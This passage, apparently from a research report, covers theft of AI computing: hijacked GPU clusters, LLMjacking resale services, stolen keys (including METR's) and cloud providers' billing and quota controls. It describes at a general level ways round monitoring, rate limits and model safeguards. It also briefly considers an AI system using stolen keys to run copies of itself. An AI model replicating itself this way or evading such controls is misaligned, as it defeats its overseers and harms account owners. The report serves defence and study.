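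SANSAR interferes with the Nvidia software that supplies readings to monitoring tools, so the tools show 0% GPU use and invented temperature and power figures. This is a more serious deception than the one in ShadowRay 2.0, where an administrator who doubted Ray's dashboard could have checked the GPU directly. An owner could still measure the server's electricity use from outside, or notice that legitimate jobs were running slowly.

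There seems to be no public estimate of how many machines SANSAR has infected, so it is better evidence of how thieves hide than of how much computing power they steal.

| Campaign | Machines | Estimated value | Time reported | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay | hundreds of clusters, mostly with GPUs | almost $1 billion, basis unclear | about seven months for some machines | Oligo Security studied exposed Ray servers |
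| ShadowRay 2.0 | several clusters, one with over 1,000 machines | $3 million to $4 million a year for the largest | possibly 14 months for the campaign | Lumelsky and Elbaz re-examined Ray |
| SANSAR | unknown | unknown | unknown | Elastic Security Labs analysed an intrusion |

### Clusters with better protection

The Ray campaigns provide little evidence about how well access controls work, because the victims had left out the most basic one, a login requirement. Academic supercomputers did require logins in 2020, and intruders got in with stolen ones. That May, computing centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland shut out their users while they investigated. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so a login stolen at one can give an intruder access to another.

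The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, described two sets of break-ins that spring. In one set, the intruders mined cryptocurrency, doing so only at night on some machines. The team didn't know the motive for the other set. ARCHER, a British supercomputer in Edinburgh, was closed to users for more than a week. It had nearly 5,000 linked machines but no GPUs, so it would have been poorly suited to running a large AI model. The centres don't appear to have published the value of the computing they lost or how long the intruders had access.

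An intruder at South Korea's National AI Data Center got past a stronger barrier. The centre serves around 200 institutions and commercial clients, and in August 2026 it added Nvidia B300s, which are newer and faster than H100s. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the intruder used a flaw in Nvidia's GPU software to enter a container. From there, the intruder reached the hypervisors, the programs that divide physical servers into virtual machines for different customers. NHN Cloud, which runs the centre, dated the first attempt to 29 November and announced the breach a week later.

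NHN Cloud found malware on some hypervisors and found that some customers' servers had contacted outside addresses, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026). The company had not identified the faulty version of the Nvidia software. It is too early to count this as a theft of computing, but the intruder reached the part of the system that controls other customers' machines, and that access would be useful to someone trying to take many GPUs at once.

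Thieves could also try to steal the keys to rented GPU machines. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that an intruder was active for 16 days at Brev, an Nvidia service that gives developers access to such machines. The intruder may have obtained keys to customers' machines, but the investigation found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

### Mining on AI gateways

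Thieves also mine cryptocurrency on AI gateways, which are servers that pass requests to AI models. PoeLLM, for example, infected LiteLLM gateways. A gateway may have no AI chips, but it often holds credentials for using the models.

*When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (Arribas Lopez, 2026) describes a case from the security firm Darktrace. A customer's gateway on AWS had accepted login attempts from anywhere on the internet. On 12 June 2026, the gateway downloaded a miner and contacted a mining pool a few minutes later. Darktrace recognised the pool's address and alerted the customer, and the machine was later shut down.

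The next day, someone used another user's key in the customer's AWS account from an unfamiliar address in Vietnam. They tried and failed to use Amazon's hosted AI models, and also tried to create a new user. Arribas Lopez found too little evidence to connect this activity to the miner on the gateway.

Other firms have seen similar attacks. Microsoft (2026) investigated activity against three AI systems, one of them a LiteLLM gateway, and warned that such systems hold many credentials and permissions in one place. The security firm Wiz ran decoy AI services for 90 days and recorded mining and credential theft, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Neither finding shows how many GPUs thieves have obtained, because Microsoft investigated a few intrusions and Wiz used decoys.

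### Why the thieves mined

Mining earns little from an A100 compared with the chip's rental price. Lang's ratio is only a rough guide to GPUs, but by that ratio a miner would earn less than seven cents an hour from a chip that rents for $3.50 an hour. A thief who rented the chip to someone else at a tenth of the normal price would make 35 cents an hour.

Renting out the stolen computing power would require finding customers, however, and many of the thieves seem to have taken whatever machines they could find. Some of the ShadowRay 2.0 scripts checked only whether a machine had at least four processors, and the thieves later raised that minimum to eight. At first they mined Monero, which makes poor use of an A100 GPU. They added a miner designed for GPUs only in the second phase of the campaign.

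Running a large model would also be harder to hide than mining. Mining software can share a GPU with the owner's jobs if enough memory is free. A large model may need nearly all the memory on several linked GPUs, so the owner's jobs would fail or the model would not load. The thief would also have to copy hundreds of gigabytes of model files to the cluster, unless the owner already had a suitable model there.

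In both ShadowRay campaigns, some of the compromised clusters had working AI models on them. One server that Lumelsky and Elbaz examined gave access to a compressed archive of 240 gigabytes of source code, models and data. An intruder who wanted to use AI could have started with what was already installed, so the thieves' choice to mine cryptocurrency is better evidence of what they wanted than of what they could have done.

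### Whether anyone has run large models on stolen clusters

No published case appears to show thieves training or running a large model of their own on a stolen GPU cluster. The nearest case comes from Zenity Labs, a security research group that put decoy AI servers on the internet. Between March and May 2026, three operators connected their own AI agents to the models these servers appeared to offer. Two of the agents were tools for finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and the third was helping to reverse-engineer websites.

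Those operators used a model that the server's owner seemed to be running already, so they did not have to take control of the hardware or load a model themselves. The case shows that people look for free AI computing to support hacking. Because the servers were decoys, it doesn't show how much computing anyone has taken from real owners.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that it has never happened. Miners can be detected because they contact known pools, which is how Darktrace found the miner on the gateway. Oligo Security identified a thief from a pool's public rankings. A stolen cluster running a language model would not contact a mining pool, and on a machine built for AI its activity could look like the owner's own work.

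## Theft of access to hosted AI models

In LLMjacking, the thief only has to send requests with someone else's key, because the provider supplies both the model and the GPUs. A thief who breaks into a GPU cluster still needs a model to run on it.

A request contains text, such as a question or some computer code. The provider splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs the model on its own GPUs and sends back an answer. It charges the key's owner for the tokens in both the request and the answer, usually at a higher rate for a more capable model. A program can send many requests at once, and the provider spreads them over its available GPUs, so the thief uses these machines without logging in to any of them.

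Unit 42, which calls this crime token jacking, explains that many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can use, because a limit could interrupt a customer's work. The providers bill for the tokens later, so a victim may not discover the theft until the thief has used a large number of them.

### The key stolen from METR

The researcher had written the app that exposed METR's key largely with AI, and ran it on a personal machine rented from AWS. METR suspects that the attacker found the app by searching recently registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. After getting the key, the attacker added a login credential to the machine to be able to return later.

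The app was open to the internet for several days, but the attacker used the key for three weeks. A copied key works from any computer until someone cancels it, so taking the app offline would not have ended the theft.

METR's staff missed about $600,000 worth of use partly because they often run large evaluations, some on unreleased models, so heavy use was normal. The donated credits also came with no bill or spending cap, and not all of the staff could see on the internal dashboard which requests the provider had refused for exceeding a limit.

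METR eventually recognised that the increase in usage didn't come from any evaluation, and told the model's developer. METR doesn't mention a warning from the developer, whereas AWS, Microsoft and Google were the first to notice several of the cloud thefts. Few victims use donated credits, but any company that uses AI heavily and irregularly could have the same trouble telling a thief's requests from its own.

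METR cut off the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine and wiped the researcher's laptop. Its security consultant confirmed that the thief had taken only the one key. METR then tightened its rules on putting credentials on personal machines and began reviewing the security of apps before researchers made them public. It also reduced false alarms, set up monitoring for unusual use of keys and hired a head of security.

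In early May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They tried stolen passwords, sent staff phishing messages and used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated, and found no sign that the hackers had reached any private data. However, it had accidentally left some unpublished results accessible through a bug, which an independent researcher found and reported.

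### How the trade began

Sysdig published the first report of LLMjacking in May 2024 and coined the name. According to GBHackers (2024), the thieves broke in through a flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and stole cloud credentials, which they used to reach hosted models, including Anthropic's Claude. CyberTalk's *LLM cyber threats loom large* explains that they meant to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid for it.

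At first, thieves used models that the victim had already turned on. CyberInsider reports that within months they were turning on models themselves. On 11 July 2024, Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models.

Sysdig's early work also produced two widely repeated cost figures, $46,000 a day in the first report and more than $100,000 a day in a later one. The first is an estimate of what a victim would be charged if a thief used the models as much as possible, and the second seems to be as well. Both are poor evidence of what victims lost in 2024.

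*LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes how some early thieves combined several stolen accounts behind a proxy. The proxy forwards each customer's request through one of the accounts and returns the answer. Customers never see the stolen credential, so they can't copy or resell it. If a victim cancels a credential, the proxy can switch to another account. Thieves also added new models quickly, including DeepSeek-V3 within days of its launch.

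### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia for reselling access to its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customer credentials exposed in public sources. Some members wrote tools to bypass the models' safeguards, and others supplied the tools to paying users. Many of the users made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

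The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. After the filings became public in January 2025, members blamed one another, and some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a scheme that might have stolen "millions" from Azure. The sender may have had a grudge, and Microsoft gives no figure of its own for the stolen use.

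In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* lists them as being in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names in case of criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the matter to the police in several countries. No final judgment appears to be public.

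Microsoft describes the seizure as an effective disruption and a strong deterrent. The members' reaction suggests that the disruption was effective, at least for a time. It is doubtful that the seizure was a strong deterrent, because other groups were selling the same kind of access more openly within a year.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Between December 2025 and January 2026, the security firm Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoy AI servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) connects some of this activity to silver.inc, a website that sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. The site advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

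The operation had three stages. Automated programs searched the internet for AI servers that anyone could use. Two to eight hours later, machines connected to silver.inc tested the servers, for example by trying the dummy keys developers use in testing, and checked which models were available and how good their answers were. Silver.inc then sold the access. Cohen and Fogel traced the website to someone who uses the name "Hecker", partly because that name appeared in the greeting on its administration page. They aren't sure whether the operation ran the first searches itself or used results from someone else's.

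Cohen and Fogel recorded 35,000 sessions from several groups over about 40 days, though the figure is often attributed to Bizarre Bazaar alone. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases. None of the sessions gave anyone useful computing power, because the servers that recorded them were decoys. Cohen and Fogel don't report how many customers silver.inc had or how much it sold.

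Many of the servers silver.inc was looking for ran software such as Ollama on the owner's own hardware. A thief using one would slow down the owner's machine but, unlike with METR's provider, would not run up a bill for tokens. Cohen and Fogel point out that the owners could have kept silver.inc out by requiring a login.

### The Google and Mandiant study

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, provides much better evidence of actual losses. It draws on cases that Mandiant investigated for victims that year, including banks, retailers, technology companies and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Some were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and for some the total reached $1 million before they cut the thief off, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).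 A company is more likely to call in Mandiant over a huge bill than a small one, so these losses are probably far above the average.

The most detailed case involves Jet Night, a service that sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that a thief who supplied it with keys sent over half a million requests within eight hours, and that the victim's charges came to nearly $1 million. Tredger (2026), in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, says only that researchers linked the thief to the service, so Jet Night's subscribers may not have made all the requests.

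The thief was sending at least 17 calls a second. If those calls account for the whole bill, each cost nearly $2. At $10 per million tokens, for example, $2 would buy 200,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. A program that writes software could use that many in one call, because it may send large amounts of code with every request.

Unit 42's figures imply a much lower cost per call. It reports that resale services can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. If 20 million calls cost $200,000, for example, each call would cost one cent and 500,000 calls would cost $5,000. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a thief has used.

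It's also possible that Jet Night's supplier took longer than eight hours to run up the million dollars. If one victim had lost that much so quickly, Google would probably have said so in its summary, which mentions only charges "exceeding $100,000 USD in a single day". TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warns of six-figure costs in six minutes, far faster than any case Google describes.

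The table compares the thefts with published totals. It includes the case of a software architect whose April 2026 bill is the first example in *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a study by the login-software company Okta.

| Victim | Value of the stolen use | Time |
|---|---|---|
| METR | about $600,000 | three weeks |
| Developers in Mexico | about $82,000 | about two days |
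| Software architect | $25,000 | not given |
| Jet Night supplier's victim | nearly $1 million | unclear, perhaps under eight hours |
| Victim in Unit 42's cases | nearly $1 million | not given |

Kirk also mentions an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. The sums are so similar that Google, Unit 42 and Kirk may be describing one or two victims rather than three.

Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that the developers in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month, so the theft cost them as much as about 38 years of ordinary use. Even a monthly limit of ten times their usual spending would have stopped the thief at $1,800.

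### Getting past logins and limits

The thieves that Google studied most often got in with a stolen cloud credential rather than a key for an AI model. A cloud credential gives them more options, because an account with enough permissions can create new keys and turn on new services. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several cases the victim had never used the AI services that the thief turned on. Such a company has no reason to be watching its AI use, although it could treat any use as a sign of theft.

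One thief used cloud permissions to get around limits on the rate of requests by repeatedly creating service accounts, which are identities for programs rather than people, and deleting each after a short time. Every new account apparently came with a fresh allowance. The thief also checked the victim's billing page to see what the theft was costing. Unit 42 adds that thieves with a developer's account can remove spending limits and turn off alerts. A limit is therefore much less useful if the account it applies to has permission to change it.

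Thieves can also get past multifactor authentication. A group that Google calls UNC6993 set up a fake sign-up page for a community of AI users. The page sent visitors to the real AI service to log in, then told them to copy data from the service and paste it into the fake page. The data contained a session token, which proves that a user has already logged in, so the thieves didn't need the password or the second proof of identity. UNC6993 also used a badly configured key to enter one company's cloud account, where it created more keys and ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

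An API key works without a second proof of identity because programs have to use it without a person present. Thieves can also test a key without alerting the owner. Markovic describes a group that collected keys from public GitHub projects and tried each with a request too small to trigger an alert.

### Where resellers get their supply

Resale services need a steady supply of keys because victims cancel stolen keys when they discover the theft. Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, which Google attributes to victims revoking keys. The outages are one of the few signs of how long stolen access lasts. The thieves lost keys often enough to interrupt the service but replaced enough of them to keep it running.

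Google calls these services LLM mixers. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports Google's finding that the people who break into companies are often not the people who run the mixers. The handover can be fast, and Unit 42 has seen a mixer start using an exposed credential within minutes.

Infostealers supply some of the access. Kirk analysed data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, released on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained thousands of working session tokens for AI services and other large technology companies, but only dozens of working API keys, fewer than one for every 50 computers. Presumably this is because most people use AI through an ordinary login.

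Thieves can reach many more developers by planting malware in software that developers install. In October 2026, an attacker put a credential-stealing program into the gateway software LiteLLM. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM's developers had accidentally published in May. They noticed and removed the file containing it but didn't cancel the key.

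The infected version was available for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen AWS credentials. In earlier cloud thefts, the thieves usually first checked how many machines they could start.

Some resellers exploit free credits rather than steal from other customers. Kirk describes Poison Claude, which collected the $100 credits that AWS gives new customers and used them to sell cheap access to Anthropic's models. A mistake by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. It would need 10,000 credits to get $1 million worth of use, which a program like PurpleUrchin's could easily collect if AWS failed to spot the false accounts. Kirk also recorded more than 105,000 attempts to register with an AI video company in one month, from only 251 internet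 addresses.

Google is probably right that Jet Night relies on stolen keys. It cites Jet Night's low price, compared with $100 to $250 a month for similar legitimate plans, and its link to a known key thief. The low price alone wouldn't prove the keys were stolen, because a reseller can also use free credits, as Poison Claude shows.

### Why resale can pay better than mining

Google expects criminals to turn increasingly from mining to LLMjacking. One likely reason is that selling stolen model access brings in more money. By Lang's estimate, a thief who mines on a stolen cloud account earns less than two cents for each dollar the victim is charged. A thief who sold model access at Silver.inc's discounts would take in 40 to 60 cents for each dollar of use at the normal price, at least 20 times as much. Kirk found discounts of up to 90% elsewhere, but even at that price a seller would take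 in about ten cents.

An unlimited plan can be much less profitable, since a subscriber pays $60 a month however much they use. Jet Night would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to take in as much as one victim was charged. Nobody has published its number of subscribers, so the operators' income can't be worked out from that bill.

Resellers need customers, and they leave evidence for investigators when they advertise, take payments and deal with complaints. But there are plenty of buyers. Unit 42 found many of these services on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, under the name "transfer stations". Several American companies don't offer their models in China, so some customers are paying for access they can't buy legally. Many buyers are ordinary software developers, and some may not realise that the service uses stolen keys.

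Unit 42 warns that a transfer station can also cheat its customers by sending their requests to a weaker model than the one they paid for, or by searching their messages for passwords and other secrets.

### What a key gives and what it doesn't

A stolen key lets a thief use a model that somebody else keeps running. For many purposes, this is better than having GPUs, because the thief doesn't need to know how to run large models and can use some of the most advanced ones, which their developers don't offer for download. The thief can also connect the model to other software. Google found one thief whose malware sent questions to a hosted model and then carried out the model's instructions on the infected machine. Criminals have also built an AI agent that takes over unprotected models and uses them to steal more credentials and mine cryptocurrency, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI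 models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026).

A stolen key also hides who is using the model. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* explains that AI providers look for abuse and close the accounts responsible, and that investigators can sometimes identify a customer from a payment. When the key is stolen, the account and the payment both point to the victim first.

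When someone steals access to a hosted model, the provider still receives every request and can refuse it, record it or cancel the key. It would have none of these controls over someone running a model on their own hardware. Storm-2139's tools got around some of Microsoft's safeguards, but a thief has to get past the safeguards again with each request, and the provider can change them at any time.

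What a key gives access to depends on whose it is. METR treats keys for public models as much less sensitive than keys that give access to unreleased models, models without the usual safeguards, or a model's hidden reasoning, which developers normally keep from customers. The March thief got a key for public models only. A determined adversary would have gained more from METR's more sensitive keys, even with only a few hours to use them.

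A stolen key gives no control over the provider's GPUs, so the thief can't use them to run or train their own model, or copy the parameters of the hosted model. Some providers let customers adjust a model with their own examples, but the adjusted version stays on the provider's machines. An AI system could use a stolen key to run more copies of itself only if the provider already offered the same model.

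Answers from a hosted model can help train another model. Unit 42 warns that foreign governments could collect these answers through transfer stations and use them to train their own models at a fraction of the usual cost. They would still need GPUs from another source for the training.

Losing a stolen key disrupts a thief less than losing a cluster of stolen GPUs. A thief who loses the GPUs running a model has to find new ones and load the model again. A program that uses a hosted model can usually store the whole conversation itself and resend it with the next key. With a dozen keys for the same model, it might lose only a few seconds when one stops working. How long a thief keeps a single key therefore matters less than how long they keep a machine, as long as they can find replacement keys and the provider doesn't learn to recognise the requests themselves.

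These limits apply to a key that works only for AI models. A stolen cloud credential may also let the thief rent GPU machines, which Google lists among the aims of the groups it studied. An unprotected Ollama server also allows more than such a key does, because anyone who can reach it can make it download and run a different model, though the hardware is often too weak for a large one.

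## What cloud providers changed and what it achieved

In 2026, thieves ran up large AI bills using Google keys that the owners had published on purpose. The dispute that followed is the best-documented case of a cloud provider changing its controls under pressure.

### How a map key became a Gemini key

A business that wants a Google map on its website puts an API key in the page's code, where any visitor can read it. For more than ten years, Google told developers that this was safe, because the key only identified which customer's project to bill. But Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that once someone turned on the Gemini models in a project, any existing unrestricted key in it could call them too, and that Google sent no warning. A thief could then copy the key from the web page and use Gemini at the owner's expense.

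Leon, of Truffle Security, searched an archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 keys that worked with Gemini. Some belonged to large financial institutions and security companies. Google had published one of its own keys by February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. There were probably more, because the archive doesn't cover the whole web. The search doesn't show how many of the keys thieves had used.

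Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Google replied four days later that the keys were working as intended. Google reclassified the problem as a bug on 2 December, after the researchers showed that it affected Google's own keys.

### A $7 budget and an $18,000 bill

Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had set a budget of A$10 (about $7) on his Google Cloud account. One morning in spring 2026 he woke to a bill of A$25,672.86, or about $18,400, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. The budget only triggered an alert. By the time he received it, Google had charged A$10,000 to his credit card, and it charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to its support staff.

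Davies was exposed through a small app, not a published map key. He had put the app online months earlier with Google AI Studio, a tool for building AI apps. He never shared its address, but an attacker found it and sent more than 60,000 requests. Google's software attached Davies's key to each one. He had turned on two-factor authentication and kept a separate key for each project, but neither helped. He later counted nine safety features that should have prevented the theft, all off by default.

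Google also had a limit of its own, which should have stopped the spending much sooner. Google caps what each account can spend on Gemini in a month, according to its payment history:

| Tier | What the customer must have done | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | linked a billing account | $250 |
| 2 | paid $100, with three days since the first payment | $2,000 |
| 3 | paid $1,000, with 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to more than $100,000 |

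Google raises customers' spending caps automatically, usually within ten minutes of their meeting the conditions. Davies's cap started at $2,000. The attacker's use pushed his spending past $1,000, and Google raised his cap to at least $20,000 during the theft. Johnson (2026), in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, reports that another customer believed his cap was $250. Google said such a cap could rise to $100,000 without any action by the customer.

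Under the tiers, past payments count as evidence that a customer can be trusted with a higher limit. But charges for stolen use also count as payments, so a thief can raise the victim's limit by stealing more. Charles Parks had to invent a training company with 10,000 students to get higher limits, while the thieves who used Davies's account got them without asking.

These thefts can also run up charges faster than a person can respond. Rod Danan runs a company that helps people prepare for job interviews, and for years his bill had never exceeded $50 a month. He told Johnson that he got an alert for a $3,000 charge and saw another $5,000 go through five minutes later. The total had reached $10,138 by the time he shut the service off.

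The forum post *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline, of an attack on a family tyre shop in Brazil. Somebody tested the shop's 2021 map key with one request a day on 8 and 9 June, then with 104 requests at midday on 10 June. The theft began three hours later, with 515,226 requests in the first hour. Google charged the shop's credit card four times in 31 minutes, for 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 reais. Google's own limit did not stop these charges, and the next one failed because the card had reached the bank's limit. Google's automated warning about suspicious activity arrived two hours after the attack.

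### Who got their money back

Google told Johnson that the problem affects the whole industry and that most cases begin with keys that customers have leaked. It told Danan it had found no evidence of fraud and refused him a refund. After *The Register* published Johnson's article, Google reimbursed both customers the article had named as sources.

| Customer | Usual monthly bill | Disputed charges | Outcome |
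|---|---|---|---|
| Davies | not given (budget $7) | about $18,400 | waived |
| Danan | under $50 | $10,138 | refused, then refunded |
| Tyre shop in Brazil | about $44 | about $14,000 | unresolved in mid-June |
| Start-up in India | about $200 | about $80,000 | Google cancelled 75% |
| Developers in Mexico | about $180 | about $82,000 | no reduction by early March |

The Indian case comes from a reply to the tyre shop's post, and the Mexican one from Tech Newsday. VPN Central's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days* reports that Google's support staff told the Mexican developers that security was a shared responsibility and left them to pay.

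Publicity seems to have helped Danan, but these cases can't show what share of victims got refunds, because people with an unresolved bill have more reason to post about it than people who got a quick refund.

The tyre shop's owners also complained that Google was giving some victims credits instead of cash. At $44 a month, the shop would need more than 26 years to use up $14,000 in credits. Meanwhile, it was paying interest on the credit card debt.

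### Restricting the keys

Google closed the gap in stages. It blocked long-dormant unrestricted keys on 7 May 2026. Gemini stopped accepting requests from any unrestricted key on 19 June (Google, 2026), nine days after the theft from the tyre shop and nearly seven months after Truffle Security's report.

Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) concludes that this fixed the core problem, because a key made for maps can no longer become a Gemini key without the owner's knowledge. Google also planned to stop accepting the old type of key altogether by September. The replacement keys work only with Gemini by default, and Google says it can quickly block leaked keys that its systems detect. Google doesn't appear to have announced that the changeover is complete.

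No one has published figures on how much theft this prevented. It should have made the keys on old web pages useless to LLMjackers. It wouldn't have stopped the attacker who used Davies's app, because that app was supposed to use Gemini. It also doesn't affect thieves who start with a stolen cloud credential, which was the most common way in among the LLMjacking cases that Google studied later that year.

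Google has since begun to close a similar gap in mobile and web apps. From 2 November 2026, apps that call Gemini through Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, must prove that each request comes from a genuine copy of the app. Developers can delay this until 21 January 2027, according to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026).

### Spending caps

For years, Google's customers could set a budget alert but not a hard limit. Competitors such as OpenAI had dealt with this problem long before Google did, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). Google customers who wanted a hard limit had to write a program that disconnected the whole project from its billing account. Aleinikov (2026) explains in *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* that this shut down everything in the project, including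 its databases, and that the billing data could arrive hours late.

Google introduced optional spending caps for Gemini in AI Studio on 16 March 2026. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced them together with the automatic tier upgrades and lower requirements for reaching each tier. These tier changes made high spending easier for customers who didn't set a cap.

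Google Cloud began a public trial of a broader version of the caps on 27 July, according to its *Cloud Billing* (2026). It made this version generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly cap that a customer can set on one service in one project. When the estimated cost passes the cap, Google pauses new requests to the service but leaves the customer's data alone. Service resumes at the start of the next month, or sooner if someone with the right permissions lifts the cap. A thief whose key still works could therefore use the service again each month until the cost passed the cap, although Google emails the project's owners when a cap takes effect.

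The caps take effect after a delay, which Stephen and Babar put at about ten minutes in AI Studio. They say customers must pay for anything used in the meantime. At the rate Danan reported, ten minutes could cost $10,000. In late May, one customer with a €600 limit was charged €1,006.55, according to *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026). About €409 of that came in a surge, so the account must have been within €3 of its limit when the surge began. If the surge lasted much longer than ten minutes, the cap failed.

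Google now also limits how much some accounts can spend on Gemini in any ten minutes, to $10 in the lowest paid tier and $200 in the higher ones. If an account has both this limit and a spending cap, a thief should overshoot the cap by only about $200. Without a cap, a thief could still spend $28,800 a day under the $200 limit. That limit would have held the tyre shop's two-hour loss to about $2,400, but it would hardly have slowed METR's thief, who averaged $29,000 a day.

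Paying in advance limits losses more reliably. New Gemini customers now prepay by default, buying at least $10 of credit at a time, and their keys stop working when the balance reaches zero. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's billing page, mentions the same ten-minute delay. Customers can also have Google top up the balance automatically, but this gives a thief more to spend unless the customer limits the top-ups.

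The November caps cover Gemini and a few services that run customers' code on demand. Aleinikov points out that they don't cover Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, or Google's container clusters. Even for the services they cover, the caps don't stop machines that are already running. Someone who takes over an account to rent GPUs can therefore keep running up charges after the owner has capped Gemini. Amazon's budgets can stop some machines automatically, but only if the customer sets this up. Microsoft's built-in spending limit applies only to accounts that run on free or prepaid credits.

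### Why Google keeps the service running

Google avoids cutting customers off because a sudden outage harms honest ones. When an app becomes popular overnight, its usage can look much like that of a stolen key, and a hard limit would take the app offline just when it was gaining users. Google told *The Register* that it would keep raising limits automatically.

That argument is good for a business whose AI use has been growing for months, but much weaker for the tyre shop, which had barely used Gemini before and was suddenly sending about 143 requests a second. An outage would have harmed only the thief. Google could have let established AI users keep automatic increases and required everyone else to approve them.

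Google sometimes cuts off a service when it is confident that a thief is using it. A customer's post, *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*, quotes a notice suspending a Gemini project for "abusive activity consistent with hijacking". The disagreement is about how much evidence Google should need and who should pay while Google gathers it.

Since 24 July, Google has also shown customers early warnings of unusual AI spending, based on estimated costs. These warnings are daily, so they are more useful against a theft that lasts for weeks than one over in two hours.

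### GPU quotas for new accounts

Amazon and Google generally give new accounts a quota of zero for their most powerful GPU machines. The customer has to request an increase, and the provider can ask what the machines are for or wait until the account has a payment history. Google's free trial excludes GPUs. The providers don't seem to have published when these defaults began or how much theft they have prevented.

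The quotas make fraud slower. A program like PurpleUrchin's could open thousands of accounts, but each would need a separate review before it could rent a large GPU machine. That limits automated fraud to ordinary processors and small free allowances, some of which providers have since withdrawn.

Thieves have got around quotas by persuading the provider to raise them, as Parks did, or by taking over accounts with high quotas. A company that trains AI models needs a large GPU quota, and a thief with its administrator's credentials can use that quota. Providers usually set a separate quota for each region, which may explain why the thief in Microsoft's example launched GPU machines in one region after another.

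Quotas also depend on scarcity. When GPUs are in short supply, providers have a commercial reason to check who is asking for them. If GPUs became plentiful, providers might raise their default limits to win customers.

### Compulsory multifactor authentication

The large providers offered multifactor authentication for years before they required it. Amazon began requiring it in May 2024 for the root user, the login with complete control of an account, starting with the accounts that manage large organisations. Microsoft began enforcing it for its Azure management website in October 2024 and for command-line tools a year later. Google announced in November 2024 that it would phase in a requirement during 2025.

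The USAID attacker was mining cryptocurrency on Microsoft's machines in the same autumn that Microsoft's requirement began. Agencies could have turned on the protection before Microsoft required it.

The evidence for multifactor authentication is better than for the other controls. Microsoft's researchers compared business customers' accounts with and without it, and reported in 2023 that it reduced the risk of compromise by more than 99% overall and by 98.56% when the password had already leaked. Customers who turn it on voluntarily are probably more careful in other ways, so the true effect may be smaller. The second figure is more convincing because a leaked password exposes careful and careless customers equally.

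The share of break-ins to Google's cloud that used weak or missing credentials fell during 2025, but this is weaker evidence that providers' changes worked, because attackers were turning to software flaws at the same time.

Thieves can still get in with stolen session tokens, as UNC6993 did, or with the keys that programs use. Amazon's requirement for root users doesn't cover every less privileged user or key, and some of these can start thousands of machines.

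### Automatic restriction of leaked keys

Providers search public code for their customers' keys, and GitHub alerts them when it finds one. Amazon then warns the customer and attaches a policy to the user whose key leaked. The policy blocks actions that thieves commonly take, such as starting machines or creating new users, but leaves the key working for many other purposes. Amazon doesn't cancel the key because doing so could break the customer's own software, which is the same reason Google gives for avoiding hard limits.

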